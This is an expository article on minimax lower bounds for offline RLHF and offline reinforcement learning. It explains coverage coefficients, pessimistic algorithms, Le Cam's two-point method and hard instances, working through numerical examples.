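# Minimax lower bounds for offline RLHF: why no algorithm can reliably match policies the preference data barely cover

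## What does it mean to compete with a policy, and what is coverage?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. In offline RLHF, the dataset of judgements is fixed, and the training algorithm cannot collect more. The dataset provides a lot of information about responses that appear in it often and very little about others. Theorists summarize this unevenness with a number called the coverage coefficient, and the best known guarantees for offline RLHF weaken as it grows. Minimax lower bounds are theorems about how much of that weakening is unavoidable for any algorithm.

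### Prompts, responses and labelled pairs

In the theory's simplified setting, a language model receives a prompt x, produces a complete response y, and the interaction ends. A policy π gives the probability π(y | x) of each response to each prompt, so a language model is a policy. Each response has a true reward r(x, y), an unobserved number that measures its quality. This one-step problem is a contextual bandit, and many RLHF methods use it to simplify the multi-step problems of reinforcement learning (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

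The responses in the dataset come from a reference policy, π_ref, typically a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers. For each prompt, π_ref generates two responses and a person marks the better one. Liu and colleagues give a real pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of several language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is good to check a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The label doesn't show how much better that answer was, or how good a third answer would have been. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines online RLHF as the setting in which the learner can generate new answers and collect labels on those too.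 In offline RLHF, the learner has only the n labeled pairs already in the dataset.

The two PRISM answers came from different models, but the theorems usually assume that one policy produced both responses, which keeps the notation simple. If the responses came from another model, one measures coverage against that model instead, as *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) makes explicit.

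Getting from labels to rewards takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which response y beats response y′ with probability

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 0.5 gives 62%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. A learner can then look for the reward function that makes the recorded labels most probable. Under this model everyone has the same reward function, whereas Liu and colleagues describe real feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to the next. This simplification does little harm when proving limits, because if some problems are hard even when people follow a known formula, a larger class that also includes problems with messier labellers cannot be easier in the worst case.

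Labels depend only on differences in reward. If we add 5 to the reward of every response to some prompt, every labelling probability stays the same, so we cannot detect the shift from any amount of data. The shift does not affect comparisons between policies, because it changes each policy's average reward by the same amount.

### Comparators and coverage

J(π) denotes the average true reward of a policy π over prompts and the responses it generates. The learner returns a policy π̂, and its suboptimality against another policy π*, called the comparator, is J(π*) − J(π̂). To compete with a policy is to guarantee a small suboptimality against it. The comparator is often the best possible policy, but *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) allows any policy of interest. This is useful because data that are inadequate for finding the best policy may still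 be good enough for matching a decent one.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, one short, one medium and one long, with these rewards and probabilities:

| Response | True reward | π_ref | Comparator π | Ratio π/π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Long | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |

The reference policy earns 0.25 on average, the comparator in the table earns 0.65, and the best policy, which always gives the long response, earns 1. A learner that always gave the medium response would earn 0.5. Its suboptimality would be 0.15 against the comparator, 0.5 against the best policy, and −0.25 against the reference policy, which it beats.

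The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio in the last column, here 5, because the comparator gives the long response five times as often as the policy that produced the data. Chen and colleagues use this maximum. Huang and colleagues instead average the ratio over the comparator's responses, E_π[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], which for the table is 0.2 × 0.33 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 5, or about 2.87. With many prompts, both the maximum and the average are taken over prompts as well as responses. Other variants measure coverage through features of the responses.

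Neither number can fall below 1. The maximum can't because both sets of probabilities sum to one, so the comparator's probabilities can't all be smaller than the reference policy's. Both numbers equal 1 when the comparator is the reference policy. If the comparator always gives the same response, both equal one divided by the reference policy's probability of that response, so the always-long policy has C = 10.

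In other cases the largest ratio and the average ratio differ. For example, a reference policy might give three responses with probabilities 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001, while a comparator gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01. The largest ratio is 10, but the average is 1.08 because the comparator gives the badly covered response 1% of the time. The average is arguably the fairer measure, since an error about a response the comparator rarely gives has little effect on the estimate of the comparator's value.

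Coverage is easier to picture as a count of pairs. Among 1,000 pairs from the reference policy in the table, about 180 compare the long response with a different one. If π_ref gave the long response with probability 0.001, only about 2 pairs would do so, and the always-long policy would have C = 1,000. At probability zero, C is infinite, and no method can reliably find the better policy from the data alone. C for the best policy also can't be determined from a dataset, because, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, its definition involves the policy that the learner is trying to find.

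The data have single-policy coverage, which the literature calls single-policy concentrability, when C is small for the comparator. All-policy coverage requires C to be small for every candidate policy, which can be a much stronger requirement. Suppose there are 1,000 possible responses, and π_ref gives the best one half the time and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 999. The policy that always gives the best response has C = 2, but a policy that always gives the same one of the others has C of about 2,000.

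*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) centres its analysis on the single-policy coefficient for a similar reason. It places datasets on a spectrum from expert data, where the reference policy is already the best policy and C = 1, to data that cover every action, including the poor ones. Real datasets often lie in between, and the person using one may not know where.

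### Pessimism and its guarantee

Greedy methods estimate the rewards from the dataset and choose whatever looks best. They need all-policy coverage because they can overestimate actions that the dataset barely covers. Chen and colleagues show this with two actions, worth 1 and 0, whose rewards the learner observes directly with noise of standard deviation 1. The dataset holds N − 1 observations of the good action and one of the bad action. That single observation comes out above 1 about 16% of the time, and the greedy learner then tends to pick the bad action. Because more observations of the good action don't correct this error, the expected loss stays above 0.075 however large N becomes, even though C for the good action is almost exactly 1. With a thousand such bad actions instead of one, the learner is almost certain to seriously overestimate at least one of them.

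Pessimism is the standard remedy. The learner considers every reward function consistent with the data, scores each policy by its value under the least favourable of them, and picks the policy with the highest score. A rarely sampled response might be bad under one of these functions, so policies that favour it score poorly. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) apply this approach to preference data in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keeping the reward functions that explain the labels nearly as well as the best-fitting one. They score each policy by how far its reward exceeds that of a fixed reference distribution, because labels reveal only differences in reward. Pessimistic methods typically guarantee that, after n comparisons, the learned policy's suboptimality against a comparator with coefficient C is at most of order √(C/n).

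"Of order" leaves out a term for the size of the class of reward functions under consideration. The bounds also assume realizability, meaning that the true reward function belongs to that class. The bound by Huang and colleagues has a further factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, which they attribute to the Bradley–Terry model itself. To get the √C, their method needs a setting tuned to the comparator. The method of Zhan and colleagues needs no such tuning, but its search over policies and reward functions is computationally hard in general.

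To guarantee a loss of at most ε, the learner needs roughly C/ε² comparisons, so a comparator with ten times the coefficient requires ten times the data. To illustrate with the three responses, we can use the average version of C and set all the hidden factors to 1. With 1,000 comparisons, the learner comes within √(10/1,000) = 0.1 of the always-long policy and so earns at least 0.9. With 10 comparisons, the bound on the loss against that policy is 1, which guarantees nothing. The bound against the comparator in the table is only about 0.54, so the learner still earns at least 0.11. With little data, then, the guarantee against a worse but better-covered policy can be more useful.

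### How to read a minimax bound

An upper bound like √(C/n) describes one algorithm on every problem in some class. To find out whether a cleverer algorithm could do better, one needs a statement about all algorithms, and it is surprisingly easy to word one that is false. For any single problem, some algorithm loses nothing at all: the one that ignores the data and always returns that problem's best policy. A lower bound therefore has to range over many problems at once. Papers write it like this:

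inf over π̂ of sup over problems of E[J(π*) − J(π̂)] ≥ L.

Here "sup" and "inf" mean roughly "largest" and "smallest". An algorithm π̂ is any rule that turns a dataset into a policy, however long it takes to run. Its worst case is the problem in the class on which its expected suboptimality is largest. The inequality means that even the algorithm with the smallest worst-case suboptimality has an expected suboptimality of at least L on some problem in the class. That problem may differ from one algorithm to another, and the best algorithm may still do very well on many problems in the class.

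Chen and colleagues introduce the same construction through a guessing game, in which a test must identify which of several known distributions a sample came from. The test is judged by its largest error over all the distributions, because a test that always answers "the first" is never wrong when the first distribution is the true one, but always wrong otherwise. Proofs of lower bounds for offline learning usually turn the learning problem into this game, using distributions too similar to tell apart from the data.

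A lower bound also depends on the class of problems considered. In a bound about coverage, the class typically contains the problems in which the best policy, which serves as the comparator, has a coefficient of at most C. If the lower bound for this class is of the same order as some algorithm's upper bound, the two determine the rate, and no other algorithm can improve on the worst case by more than a constant or, often, a logarithmic factor. If the orders differ, there may be a better algorithm, or a better proof of either bound.

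Rashidinejad and colleagues found both situations in a single setting, a bandit without prompts in which the learner observes noisy rewards. When C is at least 2, the loss of their pessimistic algorithm and the lower bound are both of order √(C/N), ignoring logarithms, where N is the number of observations. When C is below 2, the lower bound shrinks exponentially in N, far faster than the pessimistic algorithm's guarantee. A much cruder method, choosing the action that appears most often in the data, also has a loss that shrinks exponentially, because C below 2 means that the best action makes up more than half of the expected data. The factor √(C/N) in that range is therefore due to the algorithm, and someone who knew that C was below 2 could avoid it by choosing the most common action.

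Huang and colleagues ask whether overoptimization happens because existing algorithms use preference data poorly or because the data lack information that any algorithm would need. Overoptimization is the decline in a model's true quality as training moves it towards responses that the labelled data barely contain. Algorithms are clearly part of the cause, since greedy methods need all-policy coverage, while pessimistic methods need coverage of only a single comparator. But a pessimistic learner's guarantee is still only √(C/n), which is weak when the data barely cover the comparator. This leaves open whether the remaining factor of C comes from the algorithm or from the data.

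## Why can no algorithm tell whether a rarely sampled response is better?

The remaining factor of C comes from the data. Zhan and colleagues prove this in Theorem 3 of the paper that introduced their pessimistic method. For any C above 1, every algorithm has an expected suboptimality of at least order

min{C − 1, √((C − 1)/n)}

on some problem where the best policy has a coefficient of at most C. When C is at least 2, C − 1 lies between C/2 and C. With enough data the bound is then of order √(C/n), so it depends on C and n in the same way as the pessimistic guarantee. For C of at least 2, the proof uses one prompt, two responses and a few lines of algebra.

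### Two problems that differ in one reward

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives A with probability 1/C and B otherwise, so A is rare when C is large. Response B has reward 1/2. Response A has reward 1/2 + x in one problem, A-better, and 1/2 − x in another, A-worse. The gap x is a number between 0 and 1/2, chosen at the end of the proof. Problems built to prove lower bounds are called hard instances, and Zhan and colleagues adapted this pair from one that Rashidinejad and colleagues designed for learners that observe noisy rewards.

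The bound concerns problems in which the best policy has a coefficient of at most C, so A-better and A-worse must both meet that condition. In A-better the best policy always gives A, and its coefficient is exactly C. In A-worse the best policy always gives B, and its coefficient is 1/(1 − 1/C), which is at most 2 when C is at least 2. The construction would fail with C = 1.5, because response A would make up two thirds of the data and the best policy in A-worse would have a coefficient of 3. For C between 1 and 2, Zhan and colleagues add a second starting point at which the right choice is already known. The learner then faces the uncertain choice only a fraction C − 1 of the time, so their bound falls to zero as C approaches 1.

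We can give the learner n, C, x, the reference policy, the Bradley–Terry formula and both candidate reward functions. Realizability holds because the true reward function is one of the two. The learner is missing only whether A is better than B. It can't infer this from how often A appears, because the reference policy is the same in both problems.

Suppose the learner returns a policy that gives A with probability p. In A-better, this policy loses x whenever it gives B, for an average loss of x(1 − p). In A-worse, it loses x whenever it gives A, for an average loss of xp. The two losses add up to x for every p, so no single policy does well on both problems. A learner can do better only if it tends to choose a higher p when its data come from A-better than when they come from A-worse.

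### How much a label reveals

Each comparison contains two independent responses from the reference policy. If both are A or both are B, their rewards are equal and the label is a fair coin flip in either problem. These pairs are useless for deciding between the problems. The useful pairs contain one A and one B, and they turn up with probability

2 × (1/C) × (1 − 1/C), which is less than 2/C.

In a useful pair, A wins with probability σ(x) in A-better and σ(−x) in A-worse. The ratio of these probabilities is e^x, so by Bayes' rule each win for A multiplies the odds of A-better by e^x, and each loss divides them by e^x. Each useful label therefore moves the log-odds up or down by x.

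If A-better is the true problem, A wins a little more often than it loses, and the log-odds drift upwards. The average gain per useful pair is

x × (σ(x) − σ(−x)) = x × tanh(x/2) ≤ x²/2.

This average gain is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two label distributions. It measures how much evidence an observation provides, on average, in favour of the distribution that produced it. A smaller gap both reduces A's winning margin and makes each win weaker evidence, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of useful pairs the learner needs.

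KL divergences add up over independent observations, and pairs of identical responses contribute nothing. For a whole dataset of n comparisons, the divergence between the two problems is at most

n × (2/C) × (x²/2) = nx²/C.

### Le Cam's two-point method

The statistician Lucien Le Cam developed the method that derives a limit on learning from this limit on evidence. It uses a second measure of difference, the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. TV is 0 when datasets from the two problems have the same distribution, and 1 when it is always possible to tell from a dataset which problem produced it. The overlap between the two distributions is 1 − TV.

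The learner's p depends on the dataset. Let p₊ be its average over datasets from A-better and p₋ its average over datasets from A-worse. Because p always lies between 0 and 1, these averages can differ by at most TV. The sum of the learner's expected losses on the two problems is therefore

x(1 − p₊) + xp₋ = x(1 − (p₊ − p₋)) ≥ x(1 − TV).

This step treats the learned policy as a guess about which problem is real, with p as the confidence in A-better. Even an algorithm that isn't designed to identify the problem makes this guess when it sets how often to give A. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) uses the same reduction in problems with many steps, where the returned policy serves as a randomized test between two candidate environments.

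The remaining step is to bound the overlap using the KL divergence. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, in a version that *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) lists among its standard tools, gives

1 − TV ≥ ½ × e^(−KL).

The two losses therefore sum to at least (x/2) × e^(−nx²/C), and the larger of them is at least half of that:

larger expected loss ≥ (x/4) × e^(−nx²/C).

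This holds for any x up to 1/2, so the proof can pick a value that makes the right-hand side large. Taking x = √(C/n) makes the exponent −1, and the bound becomes

x/(4e) = √(C/n)/(4e), or about 0.092 × √(C/n).

x stays within 1/2 only if n is at least 4C. With fewer comparisons, we can set x = 1/2, and the bound is at least 1/(8e), or about 0.046.

To give a strong lower bound, the gap x must be small enough that the learner can't reliably tell from the labels which response is better, but large enough that choosing the wrong one causes a significant loss. With C = 100 and n = 10,000, a gap of 0.01 gives a bound of about 0.0025, a gap of 0.1 gives 0.0092, and a gap of 0.3 gives 0.000009.

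The constant 0.092 depends on the inequalities used in the proof. Zhan and colleagues bound the KL divergence more loosely and get about 0.051. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) proves that e^(−1/e), about 0.69, can replace the ½ in the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which raises the constant to 0.127. Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), gives 0.146 here, although it is useless once the KL divergence reaches 2. The order √(C/n) is the same in every case.

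The bound also gives a minimum sample size, which is how Chen and colleagues state their lower bound for learning from observed rewards. To guarantee an expected loss of at most ε, for any ε below 0.046, an algorithm needs at least C/(118ε²) comparisons. The pessimistic guarantee required roughly C/ε². The factor of 118 is a constant, and both numbers grow in proportion to C.

### Ten thousand comparisons, two hundred useful ones

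If C = 100 and n = 10,000, then x = √(100/10,000) = 0.1. Response A has reward 0.6 in A-better and 0.4 in A-worse, while B has reward 0.5 in both. About 198 of the 10,000 comparisons contain one A and one B. On average, A wins 52.5% of these in A-better, or about 104, and 47.5% in A-worse, or about 94. The standard deviation of the number of wins is about 7, so the two averages are only 1.4 standard deviations apart. If A wins 99 of the 198, that result is equally likely under both problems.

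The theorem gives a loss of at least 0.1/(4e), or about 0.009, on one of the two problems. We can compare this with the expected losses of some simple rules:

| Rule for choosing a response | Loss in A-better | Loss in A-worse |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0.100 |
| Always B | 0.100 | 0 |
| A or B with equal probability | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Whichever won more of the useful pairs | 0.024 | 0.024 |
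| A only if it won at least 56% of them | 0.082 | 0.001 |

No algorithm has a better worst case on this pair of problems than choosing the response with more wins, which still picks the wrong response about 24% of the time. The true limit is therefore about 0.024, between two and three times the theorem's 0.009. The proof uses the looser bound because it has a short formula that holds for every C and n in its range.

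The last rule in the table behaves roughly like a pessimistic learner. It gives a rare response only when the evidence for it is strong, so it is very safe when A is worse but misses most of the available gain when A is better. Its loss of 0.082 is consistent with a guarantee of order √(C/n), which is 0.1 here. Even a cleverer method would lose something in at least one of the two cases, because no rule can bring the sum of the two losses below about 0.048.

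The loss of 0.024 is about a quarter of the 0.1 at stake, and it is small in absolute terms because the hard problems have a small gap. When the same 10,000 comparisons cover A less well, the proof works with a larger gap. At C = 2,500, the dataset contains about 8 useful pairs, the gap can be as large as 1/2, and the bound is 0.046. At C = 10,000, it contains about 2 useful pairs, and the bound is 0.097.

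More data help, but slowly. To pick the right response 95% of the time with a gap of 0.1, a learner needs about 1,080 useful pairs. With C = 100, collecting that many takes nearly 55,000 comparisons. If the reference policy gave A and B equally often, half of all pairs would be useful and about 2,200 comparisons would be enough. The labellers and rewards are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from how rarely A appears.

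### When the response never appears

If the reference policy never gives A, C is infinite and every label compares B with itself, so there are no useful pairs. With x = 1/2, A has reward 1 in A-better and 0 in A-worse. Datasets from the two problems have identical distributions, so TV is 0 and the two expected losses sum to exactly 1/2. The larger is therefore at least 1/4, however many comparisons the learner has. A learner that ignores the data and gives each response half the time loses exactly 1/4 on both problems, so this bound can't be improved for this pair of problems.

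A counterpart to this case arises when numerical features describe each action and the learner can choose which parts of a fixed pool of past experience to label. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) points out that if the pool leaves out a feature direction that the best policy uses, no labelling strategy can recover it from the labels alone, because none of the available labels contains information about that direction. Choosing labels carefully still helps the learner get more out of the experience that is in the pool.

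A response can also be missing from the dataset by chance. With C = 100, a dataset of 50 comparisons contains 100 responses, and there is a 37% chance that none of them is A. Some earlier lower bounds for preference learning rely on this possibility. According to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, they use a reference policy so skewed that the learner is unlikely to sample the best response even once, and they don't describe how the error shrinks once the dataset is large enough to include it. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, A appears about 200 times, and the chance that it is missing is negligible. The two-point argument still applies to this larger dataset because it depends on the noise in the labels as well as on the rarity of A.

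*Coverage Improvement* also proves a lower bound for any learner that uses only comparisons from the reference policy. Its proof uses a large family of nearly equivalent reward functions instead of a single pair, which lets the bound reflect the number of dimensions in which rewards can vary. A pair can't capture this because the learner only has to answer one yes-or-no question to tell two reward functions apart.

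### The order of the quantifiers

The theorem implies that every algorithm loses on some problem, but no single problem makes every algorithm lose, as the first two rows of the table show. An algorithm that always gives A loses nothing in A-better and the full gap in A-worse, and one that always gives B does the opposite. Someone who has only the data can't know which of these two algorithms suits the problem.

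The theorem implies that no algorithm given 10,000 comparisons can guarantee a loss below 0.009 on every problem with C up to 100. An algorithm might still return the best policy on the problem its user has. In the worked example, counting wins does so about three times in four. A good result on one dataset, or a long series of good results on problems where the rare responses happened to be bad, therefore doesn't contradict the theorem.

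The hard pair of problems depends on the sample size n, because its gap, √(C/n), shrinks as n grows. On any fixed problem, the expected loss falls much faster than √(C/n). With a gap of 0.1 and C = 100, the rule of counting wins has an expected loss of 0.024 with 10,000 comparisons and about 0.001 with 100,000. The hard pair for 100,000 comparisons has a gap of about 0.032, and on that pair the same rule loses about 0.008. So √(C/n) describes the loss on the worst problem at each sample size, but it poorly predicts how the loss falls on a single problem as data is added.

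The same lower bound holds on average if a fair coin decides whether A is better or worse than B, instead of someone choosing the worst problem for a given algorithm. This is because the proof bounds the average of the two losses before it passes to the larger one. The worst-case assumption matters more if the coin isn't fair. Suppose rare responses are usually rare because they are bad, and A is worse than B nine times out of ten. Always giving B then has an average loss of only 0.01 in the worked example, although the loss is still 0.1 whenever A is better.

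### Infinite C still leaves room for improvement

Even when C for the best policy is infinite, an algorithm can sometimes guarantee a smaller suboptimality than that of the behavioural policy, meaning the policy that produced the data. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, writes that no algorithm can. That is true of the example in which A never appears. The reference policy always gives B there, so the data cover no other policy, and any learner that sometimes gives A risks doing worse than the reference policy.

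Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: an excellent one with reward 1 that the reference policy never gives, a decent one with reward 0.5, and a poor one with reward 0. The reference policy gives the decent and poor responses half the time each, so it earns 0.25. The best policy always gives the excellent response, so its coefficient is infinite, while the policy that always gives the decent response has a coefficient of 2. Among 1,000 comparisons, about 500 are between the decent response and the poor one, and the decent one wins about 311 of them. A learner that picks the response with more wins will almost always pick the decent one. It then earns 0.5, twice as much as the reference policy but 0.5 less than the best policy.

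Two published guarantees don't depend on how well the data cover the best policy. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that their pessimistic algorithm competes with any covered action, and the method of Zhan and colleagues competes with any covered policy. If the latter method's fixed reference distribution is the one that produced the data, the learned policy also does at least as well as that distribution with high probability.

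A single prompt can also make the coefficient infinite. Suppose there are a thousand equally common prompts, and the data lack the best response to only one of them. The best policy's coefficient is infinite, because both the largest ratio and the average ratio include that prompt. With plenty of data, a learner can still come close to the best policy on the other 999. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the missing response lowers its average reward by at most 0.001. The bound of 1/4 applies to a class of problems that includes much worse cases.

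### What the construction assumes

The argument applies to any algorithm, even one with unlimited computing time, but it requires four assumptions about the problem and the data. Removing any one of them breaks the proof.

- Both problems are admissible. The class has to contain A-better and A-worse, with the same reference policy and with the best policy's coefficient at most C in each. If the learner knew that A could not be worse than B, it could always give A and lose nothing. Assumptions that tie the reward of A to the rewards of better-covered responses can have a similar effect, because they may exclude one of the two problems.

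- The problems call for different choices. The two losses sum to x because the comparator is the best policy, which changes from one problem to the other. If the comparator were the policy that always gives B, a learner could match it in both problems by always giving B. The same would happen if A had reward 0.6 in one problem and 0.7 in the other, since A would be the right choice in both. The learner would remain ignorant of the true reward, but this wouldn't cost it anything.

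- The data barely separate the problems. This depends on rare pairs and noisy labels together. If labellers always preferred the better response, however small the difference, one useful pair would settle the matter, and a dataset of 10,000 comparisons with C = 100 would almost certainly contain one. Any other record that distinguishes A-better from A-worse, such as a reliable score for A, would also add to the KL divergence and weaken the bound.

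- The data are fixed. The learner can't ask for more comparisons between A and B after noticing that it has only 198. If it could spend all 10,000 labels on that one comparison, A's expected number of wins would be about five standard deviations from an even split, and counting wins would pick the wrong response about three times in ten million.

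## How does the limit scale when rewards are observed?

Rashidinejad and colleagues, who designed the original version of the hard pair, studied datasets that record a numerical score for each action. Researchers in this area call a prompt a state and a response an action. They proved lower bounds for a bandit without prompts, for a contextual bandit with many prompts, and for problems where each action also affects what happens next. These bounds grow with C, the number of prompts, and the length of the process.

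### One state, with scores instead of labels

We use A-better and A-worse again, with A making up 1/C of the data. Each record now contains one action and a score of 0 or 1, and the action's reward is the probability that the score is 1.

Every record of A is now useful, because the learner doesn't need a rival response in the same record. With C = 100, 10,000 records and a gap of 0.1, the data contain about 100 scores for A. About 60 of these scores are 1 if A is better, and about 40 are 1 if A is worse. A learner that judges A better when more than half the scores are 1 is wrong about 2% of the time. Counting wins in 10,000 comparisons with the same gap was wrong 24% of the time. When the gap is small and C is large, a scored record provides about eight times as much evidence as a comparison, measured by KL divergence. This advantage doesn't grow with C or N, so Le Cam's method again gives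 a bound of order √(C/N), but with a smaller constant.

The pair of problems doesn't work when C is below 2, so Rashidinejad and colleagues change the data along with the rewards, giving whichever action is better a frequency of 1/C. The learner can then tell the problems apart by counting how often each action appears, without looking at the scores. With C = 1.5 and 100 records, the most common action is the wrong one less than 0.3% of the time. The lower bound and the guarantee for choosing the most common action both shrink exponentially when C is below 2, but at very different rates. At C = 1.5, the lower bound falls like e^(−0.69N) and the guarantee like e^(−0.06N).

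Rashidinejad and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm subtracts a penalty from each action's average score and picks the action with the highest result. The penalty shrinks as the number of records of that action grows. If the penalty is very large, the algorithm picks the most common action, which works when C is below 2 but can fail completely when C is above 2. They prove that no single setting of the penalty gives the best rate at both C = 1.5 and C = 6.

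### Copying the choice across many states

Now suppose there are S equally common states, each with its own actions A and B. A again makes up 1/C of the records in every state, but it may be better in some states and worse in others. The policy that chooses A wherever A is better still has a coefficient of C, because in each of those states the state and A occur together with probability 1/S under the policy and 1/(SC) in the data. Adding states leaves C unchanged, but if the total number of records stays the same, there are fewer in each state for determining whether A is better there.

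We can see the effect with C = 10 and 10,000 records, choosing the gap that hurts the learner most in each case:

| | One state | 25 states |
|---|---|---|
| Records of A in each state | 1,000 | 40 |
| Gap between A and B | 0.012 | 0.06 |
| Chance of choosing the wrong action | 22% | 22% |
| Average loss | 0.0027 | 0.013 |

With 25 states, the loss is √25 = 5 times larger. To bring it back down to 0.0027, the learner needs 250,000 records, or 25 times as many. Pooling records from different states doesn't help, because whether A is better in one state is unrelated to whether it is better in another.

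There are 2^S possible problems, one for each way to choose the states in which A is better. Rashidinejad and colleagues select at least e^(S/8) of these patterns, any two of which disagree in at least a quarter of the states. A policy that does well on one pattern must do badly on all the others. Fano's inequality extends the two-point argument to many alternatives. It implies that picking the right pattern takes evidence of the order of the logarithm of the number of patterns, which is at least S/8 here. The N records provide evidence of order Nx²/C. The learner therefore can't reliably find the pattern when x is below order √(SC/N), and its loss can be of that order too.

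This worst case makes all the states equally hard. Two datasets can have the same C even if one covers most states well and the other covers all of them badly. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets*, give a guarantee that distinguishes them. Apart from logarithms, and once the data contain enough records of the best action in every state, their pessimistic rule loses at most of order

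(1/√N) × Σ_s ρ(s)/√μ(s, π*(s)).

Here ρ(s) is how often state s occurs when someone uses the policy, and μ(s, π*(s)) is the fraction of records that show that state with its best action. With 25 equally common states and data containing only best actions, the sum is 5. If the best action makes up just a tenth of the records in one of those states, C rises to 10 but the sum rises only to 5.4. If this happens in all 25 states, C is still 10 but the sum is 15.8, so the same guarantee requires more than eight times as much data as when only one state is badly covered. Learning is therefore as slow as √(SC/N) only when many states are badly covered, even though one such state can make C large.

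### Data from a near-expert

When C = 1, every recorded action is the best one in its state, so the learner can ignore the rewards and copy those actions. This is imitation learning, and it can err only in states that don't appear in the data.

With a single state, this error can't occur once there is at least one record. With several states, some can be rare enough to go missing at any sample size. Suppose each of 100 states has probability 1/(N + 1), and one very common state accounts for the rest. A given rare state is missing from all N records with probability about 37%, whether N is a thousand or a million. With N = 10,000, about 37 of the rare states are missing, and their combined probability is about 0.37%. A learner that guesses between two actions in those states loses half of the reward at stake, for an average loss of about 0.0018. The loss falls as N grows only because the construction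 has to make the states rarer. It is therefore of order S/N, which falls much more slowly than the exponential rate for one state.

When C is slightly above 1, the data can also contain a small share of wrong actions. The best actions make up at least 1/C of the records, so the others make up at most 1 − 1/C = (C − 1)/C, which is a sixth when C = 1.2. The danger is that the wrong actions may all fall in the same few states.

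Rashidinejad and colleagues use this to show that copying the most common action can fail however much data there is. Suppose that a state where the choice of action affects the reward comes up just under 20% of the time. A sixth of the records show a wrong action in that state, slightly fewer than a sixth show the right one, and the remaining two thirds come from another state where no action loses reward. Then C is 1.2 and about five sixths of all records show the right action, but the most common action in the first state is still wrong, and more data make copying more likely to pick it. If that action earns 0 and the right one earns 1, the loss approaches 0.2, or C − 1. With a single state, C below 2 would guarantee that the best action is the most common one.

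A learner that uses the scores can correct this mistake, but it still faces the statistical problem from the previous section. As in the preference bound, the hard instance for C between 1 and 2 includes a safe state with a single action. This state comes up with probability 2 − C. The other S states share the remaining probability of C − 1, and their two actions are equally common in the data. Each uncertain action has about N(C − 1)/(SC) records, so the learner can't detect gaps below order √(SC/((C − 1)N)). These gaps affect only a fraction C − 1 of decisions, so the resulting loss is of order √(SC(C − 1)/N). Since C is between 1 and 2, this is the same order as √(S(C − 1)/N).

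For contextual bandits with at least two states and any C of at least 1, the full lower bound has the order

√(S(C − 1)/N) + S/N,

capped at 1 because rewards lie between 0 and 1. The pessimistic algorithm matches it up to logarithms without knowing C. With 100 states and 10,000 records, and all constants set to 1, the formula gives 0.01 at C = 1, 0.02 at C = 1.01, 0.06 at C = 1.25 and 0.11 at C = 2. Even a 1% excess in C doubles the value for perfect expert data, because a square root rises steeply near zero. Collecting more data also becomes less effective: doubling N halves the S/N term but reduces the other one by only about 30%.

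### Markov decision processes and occupancy

A Markov decision process (MDP) extends the bandit's single step to a sequence of steps. At each step the learner chooses an action in its current state, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The discounted rewards add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, and with γ = 0 the problem is a contextual bandit again.

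To define coverage, we need to know how often a policy visits each state as well as what it does there. The state-action occupancy of a policy π is

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ_t γ^t × P(the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t).

The occupancies of all state-action pairs sum to one. For example, if γ = 0.9 and a policy spends its first step in one state and all later steps in another, those states have occupancies 0.1 and 0.9. The coverage coefficient C is now the largest ratio of the best policy's occupancy d*(s, a) to the fraction μ(s, a) of records that show the same pair.

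This ratio can be large even when every good action appears often in the data. Suppose reaching some state requires three right choices in a row, and the data-generating policy makes each right choice half the time. The best policy always reaches that state, while the data-generating policy reaches it one time in eight. The ratio for each choice is 2, but the occupancy ratio at the final state is 8, before counting the action taken there.

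For γ of at least 1/2 and any C of at least 1, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a lower bound of order

√(S(C − 1)/((1 − γ)³N)) + S/((1 − γ)²N),

capped at 1/(1 − γ). Its two terms are those of the contextual bandit, multiplied by powers of the horizon.

### Placing the uncertain choice inside a longer process

For C of at least 2, the hard MDP consists of many copies of a four-state block that Rashidinejad and colleagues adapted from Lattimore and Hutter (2012). Each copy begins in a waiting state, where the process typically stays for many steps before moving to a decision state. There the learner chooses between two actions. The first leads to a good state or a bad state with equal probability. The second leads to the good state with probability 1/2 + x or 1/2 − x, depending on the copy. The process then stays in the good or bad state for a long time, and only the good state gives a reward,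 which is 1 per step. The problem is hard even if the learner knows all the rewards in advance, because it doesn't know in which copies the second action is more likely to lead to the good state.

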